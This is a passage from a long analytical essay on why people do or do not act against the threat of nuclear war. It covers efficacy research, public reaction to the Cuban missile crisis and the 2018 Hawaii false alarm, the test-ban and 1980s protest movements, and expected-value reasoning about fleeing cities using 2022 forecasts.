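The students' average score for nuclear efficacy was 3.38 out of 5, which is slightly optimistic. But their antinuclear activity averaged only 1.38 on a six-point scale where 1 meant "never", so a lack of faith in action can't be the only reason they did so little. The Cold War was ending, so many may have thought the problem was solving itself.

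People may also do little about nuclear threats because they have no simple action, comparable to recycling, whose result they can see. The students Schatz studied averaged 1.56 for environmental activity when he counted only political actions such as writing to officials. When he added three everyday ones (recycling, picking up litter and boycotting harmful products), the average rose to 1.93, which implies that the three averaged about 3.9 on their own. Some students may have recycled out of habit or to get a deposit back, but the students were far more active when they could do something simple and see the result.

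Two later studies complicate the case for efficacy. Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. Perceived tactical efficacy, the belief that particular tactics work, distinguished peace activists from inactive people, but perceived collective control did not. Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000), in *The correlates of antinuclear activism*, gave people real opportunities to take antinuclear action and found that efficacy predicted neither what they intended to do nor what they did. Only their attitudes predicted either, especially their attitudes to the particular action.

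These results conflict less than they seem to. A person who thinks petitions are useless is unlikely to favour signing one, so a measure of her attitude may partly reflect that belief. But the results do count against the idea that people will act once they have a general sense of power.

### Cause or consequence?

Feeling effective may lead people to activism or result from it. Schatz acknowledged that his study couldn't show which, because it measured differences that already existed. A study he cites by Lee and Schofield helps a little, because it measured beliefs first and behaviour later. Students who thought they could reduce the nuclear threat were more likely to later sign a petition for disarmament by both sides. But earlier activism could still have led to both the belief and the signature.

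In their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Scared stiff*, Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti thought that action usually comes before belief. They relied on cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. People who collect signatures had noticed that passers-by were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before. Someone who signs out of politeness may then read the leaflet for reasons to justify having signed.

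Friends and family could also lead people both to join a campaign and to believe it can work. Fiske reports that activists felt supported by people who mattered to them. Someone with friends in a peace group has company at meetings and hears about small successes. The friendships that got her to join may then be part of the reason she believes in the campaign.

An experiment can do more to separate these possibilities. McClenney and Neiss (1989) gave people messages about nuclear arms control that tried to frighten them, to increase their sense of efficacy or simply to inform them. Men who received the frightening message were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women who received it were more likely to act. They suggested that men learn a "macho" response to fear. This difference between the sexes comes from one experiment and needs repeating before anyone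 relies on it. The main findings also don't include any advantage for the efficacy message over plain information, which would have been the strongest support for the theory.

*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis with the same three-part design, found that people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch *The Day After*. The broadcast may therefore have been least likely to reach the people who felt most helpless.

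There is still hardly any direct evidence on whether a more hopeful leaflet brings more people to a peace group's meeting. More recent experiments have mostly tested other things. Anspach and Draguljic (2025), in a study that wasn't about nuclear weapons, found that messages about self-efficacy and group efficacy could lead people to actually support an organisation, but only in limited contexts, and many more people said they would help than did. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran survey experiments on nearly 3,000 Americans, but they measured support for nuclear strikes, not willingness to campaign.

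### Anger, love, hope and action

Sandman and Valenti advised campaigners to stop trying to frighten people and to use anger, love, hope and action instead. Anger at those responsible for the arms race would direct people's attention outwards, whereas guilt and depression turn it inwards. Love would give them someone to protect. Hope required goals that people could reach and, in the long run, a believable picture of a world without nuclear weapons. They thought the movement had barely begun to describe such a world. Although they listed action last, they thought it would often come first in practice.

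They advised that the first action should be easy, and that people should know exactly how to do it. It should be public, because people can easily disown a private act later. It should also feel effective, which is why experienced organisers begin with aims they can achieve. New recruits then need moderately difficult steps, or they will have to choose between a heavy commitment and dropping out. Campaigners should also avoid "admission standards", because newcomers who sense that they know too little will leave.

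The practical advice has better support than the emotional advice. Sutton's review found that messages work better when they include specific instructions. The evidence for appealing to anger comes largely from a study of peace activists in the early 1960s, whose most characteristic emotions were fear and anger. These people had already joined the movement, and their anger may have come from years of being ignored. The evidence for appealing to love includes a 1960s experiment on support for community fallout shelters, in which strong threats to people's families were more persuasive than threats to themselves. The more persuasive message still used fear of nuclear war, so the result fits poorly with the article's advice against fear.

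Choosing actions because they feel effective also carries a risk. A campaign can keep its members cheerful with small victories that have no effect on the chance of war. Sandman and Valenti partly recognised this, and warned that a success won't build hope if it is too small compared with the nuclear threat. But neither supporters nor organisers can easily tell which small victories matter.

### Would anyone survive?

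The social scientist Brian Martin argued in *Critique of Nuclear Extinction* (1982) that many people in the peace movement wrongly believed a nuclear war would kill everyone. He thought this belief encouraged passivity, because people who expect total annihilation have no reason to plan for anything short of it. He estimated that a major war would kill about 400 to 450 million people, mostly in the northern hemisphere. He wrote just before scientists published the first major studies of nuclear winter, so his figure leaves out what might be the largest cause of death.

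The psychological half of Martin's argument doesn't fit the activists well, because they were both the group most convinced that nobody could survive and the most politically active. *The Day After* also made Americans more pessimistic about survival. Fiske reports that after the film, both viewers and non-viewers felt more hopeless about nuclear war and had less desire to live through one, but their political activity hardly changed. Activity was already so low that it could not have fallen much, but there is no sign that pessimism about survival discourages people from trying to prevent a war.

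Believing that nothing can be done could well discourage people from preparing for a nuclear attack, and the belief is partly mistaken. Radioactive fallout, the dust that drifts down after a nuclear explosion near the ground, loses strength quickly. A rule of thumb in civil defence is that its radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. If the level is 100 units after one hour, it will be about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. The basement of a house can cut the dose to about a tenth of what it would be outdoors, and the middle of a large concrete building can cut it much further.

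A family some way downwind of a nuclear explosion might each receive 4 grays of radiation if they stayed outdoors for the first day, a dose that kills about half of people who get no medical care. In a basement they would receive about 0.4 grays, which normally isn't enough to cause radiation sickness. Going indoors at once and staying there for at least a day, as American officials advise, costs nothing and could save their lives. People who don't take shelter because they think nothing can be done may die unnecessarily.

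Sheltering can't save people close enough for the blast or fires to kill them, and it doesn't prevent famine afterward. Some climate scientists estimate that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths from hunger, though others doubt that so much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. So the person who told a pollster "Nobody left" was probably wrong about a single bomb or a limited war, but could be nearly right about many places after a large one. The 70% of Americans who rated their own chances of survival as poor in the 1980s were making a more modest claim, which was reasonable for anyone living near a likely target.

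### When resignation is accurate

Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War?*, attributed inaction to people's sense that what one individual does doesn't matter. They added that this sense can also stop people from telling real threats from empty ones. Someone who would do the same thing whether or not a leader was bluffing gains little by working out which it is. On this view, people's ignorance of nuclear policy is more a result of their resignation than a cause of it, and teaching them about missiles won't help unless it gives them some way to use what they learn.

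Psychologists who want to strengthen people's belief that they can make a difference seldom ask whether that belief would be true. A campaign might get people to write more letters by convincing each writer that hers will prevent a nuclear war, which is almost certainly false. Similarly, a doctor could make a patient with untreatable cancer more hopeful by prescribing a useless diet, and the patient might follow it faithfully.

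Resignation is accurate when it means "I can't prevent a nuclear war," which is true of nearly everyone, including most members of Congress. The fatalistic claim that nobody can prevent one is much broader, and it is false if leaders have ever averted one. A third claim, that ordinary citizens can't prevent one even by acting together, falls between these two. A questionnaire about people's confidence can't test whether it is true.

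People who feel they can influence government may also have no wish to protest. Darland cites research by Alan Marsh, who found that willingness to protest depended on both high efficacy and low trust in government. People with high efficacy and high trust were content to leave matters alone. They aren't resigned, and feeling more effective wouldn't lead them to protest, because they think the government is doing its job.

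## When have people acted, and what was different?

Large numbers of people have protested against nuclear weapons at least twice, during the campaign against nuclear testing around 1960 and in the early 1980s. They were mostly objecting to something their own governments were doing, and they had a demand those governments could meet. In October 1962, when the world probably came closest to nuclear war, most Americans followed the news, supported their president and carried on with their lives.

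### The Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced on television that the Soviet Union had put nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the United States would blockade the island. Six days later Moscow agreed to remove them. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion*, Smith (2003) reviewed the polls and found much less anxiety than popular accounts suggest, which describe a country close to panic.

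Smith's most detailed evidence comes from two small Illinois communities, one prosperous and one economically depressed. University of Chicago researchers had interviewed people there in the spring about their moods and worries, and they interviewed 547 of them again between 27 October and 4 November. Caplovitz (1963) first reported the study in *In the Shadows of the Bomb*.

| During the past week or so | Share of respondents |
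|---|---|
| Had the atomic bomb or fallout on their minds | 65% (27% in the spring) |
| Named Cuba when asked what had bothered them most | 41% |
| Spent "a lot of time" talking about Cuba | 25% |
| Changed any of their activities because of Cuba | 11.5% |
| Did anything for their safety or survival | About 4% |

The 4% is about 22 people. About 64 said they had drunk more alcohol than usual that week, though some may have been celebrating the settlement. The share who had thought about death was 29%, down from 37% in the spring, and slightly more people described themselves as very happy.

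Two-thirds of these people had the bomb on their minds, but hardly any of them took precautions. Attention may be necessary for action, but a lack of it alone probably doesn't explain why people do nothing about nuclear war.

The study probably understates how frightened people were at the worst moment. Most of the interview period fell after the settlement, and 55% of respondents said they were less worried than when they first heard the news. People in small Illinois towns also had less reason to flee than people in Chicago or Miami. One University of Michigan student told researchers of feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless". But the figures for behaviour are more reliable than those for fear, because respondents were unlikely to forget within a few days that they had stocked a cellar or left town.

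Most Americans supported the government that was taking the risk. Within hours of Kennedy's speech, Gallup polled 553 adults who had heard it, and 84% approved of the blockade while 4% disapproved. His approval rating rose from 61% in October to 74% in November. But fear of war seemed to influence which policies people wanted. In September, 51% of Americans thought sending troops to Cuba would probably lead to all-out war with Russia. Of these, 19% favoured an invasion, compared with 36% of those who thought such a war unlikely.

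Americans had shown more interest in protecting themselves the year before, during a confrontation over Berlin. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that after Kennedy urged them to prepare for an attack, so many asked for advice that the government distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. That interest had faded by January 1963, when 41% of people in a national survey chose fallout shelters as the least important of eight issues, far more than chose any other. By April only 24% expected a world war within five years, down from 53% in September 1961. People seem to have taken the peaceful end of the missile crisis as a reason to relax rather than as a warning.

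### Hawaii in 2018 and Europe in 2022

People in Hawaii had far less time to react. On 13 January 2018, an emergency worker mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the islands. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter immediately and added, "This is not a drill." People had perhaps 20 minutes to act, according to the University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons*, but officials took 38 minutes to send a correction.

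MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018) describes parents huddling with their children in bathtubs, students running across a campus to find cover, and drivers leaving their cars on a highway to shelter in a tunnel. Others waited. The emergency line on Oahu, an island of about a million people, received more than 5,000 calls, which was more than it could handle.

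DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, asked residents what they had done. Most, however, had not sought shelter immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. They had looked for more information, watched what others were doing and checked news sites and social media, which disaster researchers call "social milling". This helped spread the truth, since 16% of respondents saw and shared a tweet in which congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard called the alert a mistake. Some respondents also described a fatalistic mood while they waited.

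Looking for confirmation is reasonable when a false alarm is more likely than an attack. But if the missile had been real, someone who spent 15 of the 20 minutes checking would have had five left to find a basement. A researcher who counted only the people who took cover would also have missed most of what people did, which was to try to find out whether they needed to take cover.

Many people remained anxious for days after learning that no missile was coming, according to a study of more than a million tweets described in UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*. Twitter users aren't typical of the population, and people who were still upset probably had more reason to post. DeYoung's respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning.

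Iodine tablets were the precaution that attracted most attention in Europe in 2022. Sukin and Lanoszka reported Romania's emergency production of the tablets, which shows that officials took the danger seriously, but not how many households obtained any. A count of buyers would not measure fear of nuclear war alone, because people also had an obvious reason to fear a reactor accident. Russian troops had forced workers at the Chernobyl nuclear plant to do a 600-hour shift at gunpoint. Unlike a disarmament campaign, the tablets are also cheap and quick to get, and they protect the buyer whether or not anyone else buys them.

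### What people did with their money

People might also respond to the danger of nuclear war privately, by saving less. Suppose a family invests $100 for 20 years at 3% interest after inflation, and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a war that would make its savings worthless. If no war comes, the family will have about $181. But the chance of 20 years without a war is 82%, so the average outcome is about $148. That lower average return would give the family a reason to spend more now.

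In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod (1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who thought nuclear war was more likely were less likely to be saving money, even after accounting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. In *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, Russett and colleagues (1994) compared polls with savings over time and found that expecting war significantly reduced savings in much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

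*Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* cites several studies that connect fear of war with lower saving in the United States, but also one from 1985 that found no consistent relationship. National saving also depends on things like inflation and taxes, which may have changed in the same years as fear of war. The 1990 surveys avoid that problem because they compare individuals. But a generally gloomy person might both expect a war and see little point in saving, and researchers can't be sure they have accounted for that.

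If the effect is real, some people who told pollsters they expected a nuclear war believed it strongly enough to act on it. Like the "hedonists" in Hamilton, Chavez and Keilin's survey, they chose to enjoy their money now. Evidence on births supports the same conclusion. Burdekin and Siklos (2022), in *Armageddon and the Stock Market*, cite research by Raschky and Wang, who found that fertility rose in states closer to Cuba nine months after the missile crisis. They call the increase dramatic, but in Florida it was fewer than one extra birth for every 5,000 women.

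Investors reacted to the missile crisis within hours, but not strongly. American share prices fell on 23 October, the day after Kennedy's speech, but they had fallen further on some days that May and June. Burdekin and Siklos counted eleven days in the early 1960s on which Canadian shares fell further than they did at the height of the crisis. Mexican shares rose on 23 October.

A fall in the whole market could reflect fear of a conventional war or a recession. Finer (2021), in *No Shock Waves Through Wall Street?*, used a better test by comparing firms in places more and less likely to be destroyed. American officials and the public expected the Soviet Union to aim at large cities. On the day after the speech, the market fell by 2.63%, and firms headquartered in the ten most populous urban areas did 0.73 percentage points worse than other firms. This gap remained after Finer allowed for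 differences between industries, and it narrowed as the crisis eased. Some investors were evidently considering which cities might be hit.

It is harder to tell how likely investors thought war was. If a nuclear war would make every share worthless, and nothing else changed, a 2.63% fall would imply that the chance of war had risen by 2.63 percentage points. Finer used polls and the record of earlier crises to estimate that Americans' stated beliefs implied a 9% chance of a crisis like this ending in nuclear war. A 9% chance of shares losing half their value would justify a 4.5% fall, even for investors who didn't mind risk. Finer concluded that either investors underreacted, they minded risk less than economists usually assume, or surveys are a poor guide to what they believed.

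Stock prices also can't fully reflect the risk of a war that would destroy the stock exchange. Even a trader certain that such a war was coming would have little reason to bet on it, because they might not live to collect. But a majority of Americans in a 1963 survey thought their country could recover from a nuclear war, so investors may have expected at least some shares to keep their value. The 2.63% fall is therefore evidence about wars that investors thought they might survive, and only weak evidence about a war that would end the world.

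### The campaign against nuclear testing

Opponents of nuclear testing could point to harm already happening. In 1954 American tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was appearing in wheat and milk, so parents had reason to worry about what their children drank without having to imagine a war. Scientists such as Linus Pauling warned of leukaemia and genetic damage.

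The historian Boyer describes how experienced peace activists founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. They recruited a magazine editor and a Quaker leader as chairmen and relied on celebrities and newspaper advertisements. One advertisement showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried". In May 1960, thousands came to a SANE rally in New York, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations.

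The British movement brought more people onto the streets. The marches to or from the weapons research centre at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. That was a very large demonstration, about one in every 350 people in Britain, but a tiny share of those who disliked nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1962, about 200,000 people marched in 13 countries.

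In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. The activists deserve only part of the credit, because the missile crisis had also given both leaders a strong reason to reduce the danger. The treaty didn't slow the development of weapons much. Boyer notes that the United States conducted more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, although the earlier period included a temporary halt. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Parents who had joined the campaign because of strontium-90 had got most of what they wanted.

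Opposition to testing also grew when relations with Moscow improved and shrank when they worsened. This is the opposite of what should have happened if fear of nuclear war were enough to make people protest. A more threatening Soviet Union seems to have made Americans more willing to tolerate the tests their government said it needed.

### The protests of the early 1980s

Tension was high in the early 1980s too, yet the protests were much larger. Many people in the West now thought their own leaders were part of the danger. The SALT II treaty, which would have limited American and Soviet missiles, had failed, and NATO planned to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. Ronald Reagan's administration announced, as Meyer recalls in *How to Save the World*, that it wanted to be able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, which sounded to many people like a plan to fight one.

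American campaigners demanded a mutual freeze, while Europeans tried to keep the new missiles out. Peace Magazine estimates that five million people took part in antinuclear demonstrations in the autumn of 1983, and says that Japan, Australia and New Zealand had the largest protest rallies in their history. In Japan, hundreds of thousands demonstrated in Hiroshima and Tokyo, and tens of millions signed petitions, according to *The Power of Protest*. Even if all five million demonstrators had lived in Western Europe, they would have been less than 2% of its population. Far more people signed petitions in Japan alone, which shows how much more willing people are to do something that takes a minute.

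The protesters did not get what they asked for. No immediate freeze followed, NATO deployed its missiles, and American military spending rose. But Reagan began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war, and his administration returned to arms control talks. In 1987 the two superpowers signed a treaty to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the ones Europeans had marched against.

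Meyer, a sociologist, credits the movement with a good deal of this. He argues that the renewed talks gave the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev room for the reforms that eventually ended the Cold War. His argument relies on a long chain of causes, and Gorbachev had strong economic reasons for reform anyway. Meyer points out that politicians are reluctant to admit that protesters influenced them, so memoirs and interviews contain little evidence of it. He therefore looks for policy changes that are difficult to explain without the protests. The weakness of this method is that a researcher who overlooks another cause will credit its effects to the protesters.

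Officials' actions at the time suggest they thought public feeling about nuclear weapons made a difference, which is some additional evidence that it did. In December 1959, Dwight Eisenhower's cabinet discussed *On the Beach*, a film in which radiation from a nuclear war kills everyone. The head of civil defence complained that it left people feeling hopeless, and government analysts worried that it might turn audiences towards "radical solutions" such as banning the bomb. In the 1980s, the Reagan White House worked to defeat the freeze campaign and to take over some of its appeal.

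### Why movements grow when they do

The conditions in which these movements grew can be compared with those of the missile crisis.

| | Test-ban campaign | Early 1980s | Missile crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm already visible | Fallout in rain, wheat and milk | None | None |
| Demand on people's own government | Stop testing | Freeze the arsenals, keep out the missiles | No widely shared one |
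| Public dispute among leaders | Adlai Stevenson raised testing in the 1956 presidential election | Supporters of arms control opposed Reagan's policies | Little |
| Time to organise | Years | Years | Six days |

Visible harm helped the test-ban campaign, but it can't be essential, because the larger movement of the 1980s grew without it. Meyer puts more weight on divisions among elites. Experts usually argue about nuclear policy among themselves, and most are satisfied as long as somebody listens. When one side is shut out, it turns to the public for help, because the losers in a political fight have an interest in bringing in more people. Prominent scientists and former officials then tell ordinary citizens that the government is making a dangerous mistake, and journalists report their warnings.

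This explains why large protests don't simply follow the level of danger. But the theory is hard to test, because disagreements among experts are easy to find after a movement has grown. Such disagreements also don't always produce a large movement. In the late 1960s, scientists and senators were bitterly divided over a missile defense system, which the Senate narrowly approved in 1969. In 1967, Jerome Wiesner, the provost of MIT, had noticed "little public concern" about it either way.

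Meyer also thinks movements need demands simple enough for a placard. People who disagree about almost everything else can march together behind "stop testing". For example, opponents of missile defences included both people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and people who wanted to preserve deterrence. A simple demand also gives a government something to grant, and granting it brings the movement closer to its end.

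Existing organisations help a movement grow quickly. Churches, universities and doctors' groups already have members, meeting rooms and people used to speaking in public. Clergy preach about the bomb, and teachers design courses on it. But most of these organisations also exist in years with little protest, so their presence explains how protests spread better than why they start.

Social scientists often explain inaction by the free-rider problem. A treaty that prevents nuclear war protects people who stayed home as much as those who marched for it, so someone who wants the treaty can leave the marching to others. This helps explain why even the largest demonstrations involve a small minority. It can't explain why that minority was so much larger in 1983 than in 1973, because people could leave the work to others in both years. It also doesn't explain why only about 4% in the Illinois survey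 did anything like storing food and water, since those supplies protect the household that stores them.

### From activism to apathy

In 1959, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, even though both superpowers had been building more and better weapons. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came to its meeting in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

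Boyer finds Lifton's idea of psychic numbing incomplete as an explanation, because people should have been just as numb in 1960. He has the same objection to blaming arms manufacturers and the Pentagon, which were influential throughout the period. Instead he proposes several causes specific to the years after 1963:

- The test ban and later treaties made the danger seem smaller, and relations with Moscow did improve.
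- Tests moved underground and the government played down civil defence, so people saw fewer reminders of the bomb.
- Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy and medical wonders, which gave the atom a friendlier image.
- Nuclear strategy became a specialised subject, and the theory of deterrence suggested that the weapons existed only to prevent their own use.
- The Vietnam War took over the news and the energy of activists.

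Of these causes, only the treaty, the thaw and the end of fallout as a news story came early enough to explain the sudden drop. The student union collapsed within months of the treaty, before the American escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, before the main growth of nuclear power and before the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set out his theory of deterrence in 1967. The other causes may explain why interest stayed low for so long.

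The Vietnam War kept activists busy. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and in 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name. That year, 63% of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's main problems, and 2% listed the danger of nuclear war. But activists didn't immediately return to campaigning against nuclear weapons when the war ended in 1975, and writers were still complaining of public apathy in 1976.

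Peace Magazine adds that many activists were exhausted after a decade of work. Meyer thinks people stop protesting mainly because the government seems able to manage the problem, even if it hasn't solved it, and that fatigue matters less. The test ban fits this view well, because it removed the fallout that had worried people most but left the missiles in place. Winning a limited demand can therefore end a movement while most of the danger remains.

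### Threats since 2022

In August 2023, eighteen months after Russia invaded Ukraine, peace activists marched to a nuclear weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on the eve of the Hiroshima anniversary. The film *Oppenheimer* had just revived popular interest in the bomb. Meyer could see no more than a couple of dozen marchers in the organisers' photographs. He cites the march as an example of the work that committed activists keep doing between large movements.

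The earlier cases suggest two reasons why Russia's threats were a poor basis for a mass movement in the West. The threats came from a foreign leader whom Western voters can't remove, whereas the protesters of 1983 could vote against the politicians who had accepted the missiles. A foreign threat can also make people more supportive of their own side's weapons. Kennedy's approval rose during the missile crisis, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germans became much more likely to say that American nuclear bombs deterred attacks.

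A campaign would also have struggled to agree on a demand. Among people who feared nuclear war, some thought the West could reduce the danger by sending Ukraine fewer weapons, while others thought that giving in to threats would encourage more. As in the Vietnam years, people who wanted to do something about the war also had more immediate causes, such as helping refugees.

These explanations are plausible, but no study seems to have tested them against each other for the years since 2022. Some of the conditions have changed. New START expired in February 2026, and Trump has since used apocalyptic language towards Iran. Specialists have publicly urged Congress to restrain him, and Meyer associates such appeals beyond the usual circle of experts with the start of movements. Restoring the treaty's limits on American and Russian weapons would be a simple enough demand. It would need Moscow's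 agreement, but people marched for the test ban and the freeze even though those needed it too.

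## How large must the risk be before acting makes sense?

An action makes sense when its expected benefits outweigh its drawbacks. By that standard, most people have probably been right to stay in their cities when leaders made nuclear threats. Precautions that take little money or effort make sense at a much lower risk, as does government action. Whether it makes sense for a citizen to join a campaign depends mainly on whether she counts saving other people's lives as a benefit and whether the campaign would reduce the danger.

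### The rule for protecting oneself

Decision theory advises people to choose the action with the best average result, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) illustrates this with a traveller who thinks there is a 60% chance of sun. A sunny day without an umbrella is worth 2 points to her, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella is worth 1 in any weather. Leaving it at home averages 1.2 points, compared with 1 for carrying it, so she should leave it even though, by her estimate, she has a 40% chance of getting wet.

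Applied to a nuclear attack, the rule is to act when

p × d × s × V > C

Here p is the probability of an attack on a person's city, d is their chance of dying in the attack if they stay, s is the share of that risk that acting removes, V is the value they place on their life, and C is the cost of acting.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a strike on her city in the coming month. If she stayed, a strike would have a 50% chance of killing her, and leaving would eliminate that risk. She values her life at $10 million, so leaving is worth 1/10,000 × 0.5 × $10 million, or $500. If a month away costs her $3,000 in rent and lost work, she should stay. Leaving would break even if the chance of a strike were $3,000 ÷ (0.5 × $10 million), or about 1 in 1,700.

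The $10 million reflects what she would pay for a small reduction in her risk of death, not a sum for which she would agree to die. Someone willing to pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death values her life at $10 million in this sense. People with less money can usually pay less, and at $3 million the break-even probability rises to 1 in 500. If her partner and two children could come along for the same $3,000, and each life is valued at $10 million, it falls to about 1 in 6,700.

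Risk analysts often measure such dangers in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death. This woman values avoiding one micromort at $10. Staying for the month exposes her to 50 micromorts, and she should leave if that figure reaches 300.

Cheaper precautions make sense at lower risks. If the same monthly risk lasted a year, the chance of a strike would be about 0.12%. Stored water and a battery radio that removed only 2% of her risk of death would be worth about $120, probably more than they cost. So she could sensibly buy these supplies and stay where she is. Learning to go indoors after an explosion takes almost no money or effort, so it makes sense at nearly any risk.

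### The forecasts of 2022

Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record in prediction contests, considered whether people should leave large cities. It combined the estimates of eight forecasters, some from outside the group, and put the risk of staying in London for a month at 24 micromorts. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an average loss of about ten hours. The group judged that most people would lose more than this by moving and advised against it. If avoiding one micromort is worth $10, leaving would have been worth $240.

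J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist who had worked on Senate approval of the New START treaty, thought the risk was about 15 times higher. Both estimates come from multiplying a chain of probabilities.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO fight a nuclear war that begins within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has failed to get out | 25% | 70% |
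| If so, she dies | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of staying for a month | 24 micromorts | 370 micromorts |
| Value of leaving, at $10 a micromort | $240 | $3,700 |

The woman with the $3,000 bill should stay if Samotsvety is right and leave if Scoblic is. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from the two middle steps, and they hardly disagree about the chance of a nuclear war between Russia and NATO.

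On the first of these, Scoblic objected that 18% implies a confident answer to one of the oldest questions in nuclear strategy, whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it starts. London contains political and military leaders whom Russian planners would want to hit. He quoted General John Hyten, then head of the US nuclear command, who said in 2018 that its annual exercise always ended in global nuclear war. The forecasters replied that a question's difficulty doesn't justify an answer near 50%. Someone who knew nothing about the likelihood of four possible outcomes, ranging from a one-off accident to an attack on London, would give each of them 25%. Scoblic answered that this depends on how one divides the outcomes. Someone who listed five kinds of limited war and one kind of unlimited war would put the chance of unlimited war at only one in six.

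Scoblic's criticism is fair, but it also applies to his own 65%, which he reached by starting at 50% and adjusting upwards. Nobody has evidence from a war between two nuclear powers that could settle the matter.

The disagreement about escape is easier to resolve, because the two sides had different people in mind. Scoblic imagined residents trying to leave after nuclear weapons had exploded in Europe, when the roads would be jammed. Samotsvety's figure was for readers who had decided in advance which events would make them go, and would leave before any such explosion. Scoblic accepted that these people would have better chances, but doubted that many would follow their plan and stay away for months. For the average Londoner, his 70% seems closer to the truth.

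People who stay today can still leave later. Scoblic thought that conventional fighting between Russia and NATO would almost certainly come before a nuclear exchange, so a resident might reasonably wait for that before leaving. The only benefit of leaving now is then avoiding the risk that would remain if they waited.

The group repeated the exercise in early October, after Putin's "not a bluff" speech. Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. If Russia did, the group estimated a 2.5% chance that nuclear war would spread beyond Ukraine in the next month, and if it spread, a 14% chance of a strike on London within another month. Multiplying these two figures by the 5.3% gives about a 0.02% chance of a strike on London. The group guessed that a reader who stayed in London for one to three months would lose,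 on average, between 2 and 300 hours of life. If 50 years of life are worth $10 million, that loss is worth between about $50 and nearly $7,000.

The forecasters' best rule for personal use was to leave major cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and their estimates support it. Such an attack would raise the chance of a strike on London to 2.5% × 14%, or about 0.36%. Assuming a 78% chance of dying in that strike, leaving would be worth about $28,000 to someone who couldn't count on getting out later.

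The update also shows how fragile these estimates are. The seven forecasters' estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon within a month ranged from 0.1% to 27%. When they estimated the chance of a strike on London in October directly, their combined answer was more than three times the figure they got by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps. It should have been lower, because it allowed less time for the war to spread. The group found an error in its averaging a day after publication, and two weeks later described the estimates as somewhat out of date. The update also misquoted Scoblic, who had given a 5% chance of conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year. It reported this as a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month, about 50 times his real figure.

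Some specialists doubt that anyone should put a number on the risk of nuclear use. James Acton, who has studied nuclear escalation for more than 15 years and believes in forecasting generally, said, "I can't even estimate the order of magnitude." But Londoners still have to decide whether to stay in the city, even if they refuse to estimate the risk.

### Why political action has a different threshold

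Scoblic also objected to expressing nuclear war in micromorts or lost hours. He wrote that doing so "trivializes the apocalypse" and might lead officials to conclude that they could ignore it. These units suit a person deciding whether to leave town, because the decision affects only her own risk. They would mislead a government, because even 24 micromorts each across nine million Londoners comes to more than 200 expected deaths a month.

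Political action is more like the government's decision than the resident's, because it aims to make the war itself less likely. If a million people's campaigning cut the yearly chance of a war that would kill 100 million people from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 100,000 lives a year on average, or 0.1 per campaigner. At $10 million a life, each campaigner's share would be worth $1 million a year.

Campaigners who lowered the risk of nuclear war would never see the effect, any more than neighbours who stayed at home would. With or without the reduction, about 99 years in 100 would pass without a war, and it would take tens of thousands of years of records to tell the two levels of risk apart.

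She also gains very little herself by joining. If she would have a 30% chance of dying in the war, the campaign cuts her yearly risk by 300 micromorts, but her one-millionth share of that reduction is worth about a third of a cent to her. This is the free-rider problem, and it means that the case for joining depends almost entirely on how much she values strangers' lives.

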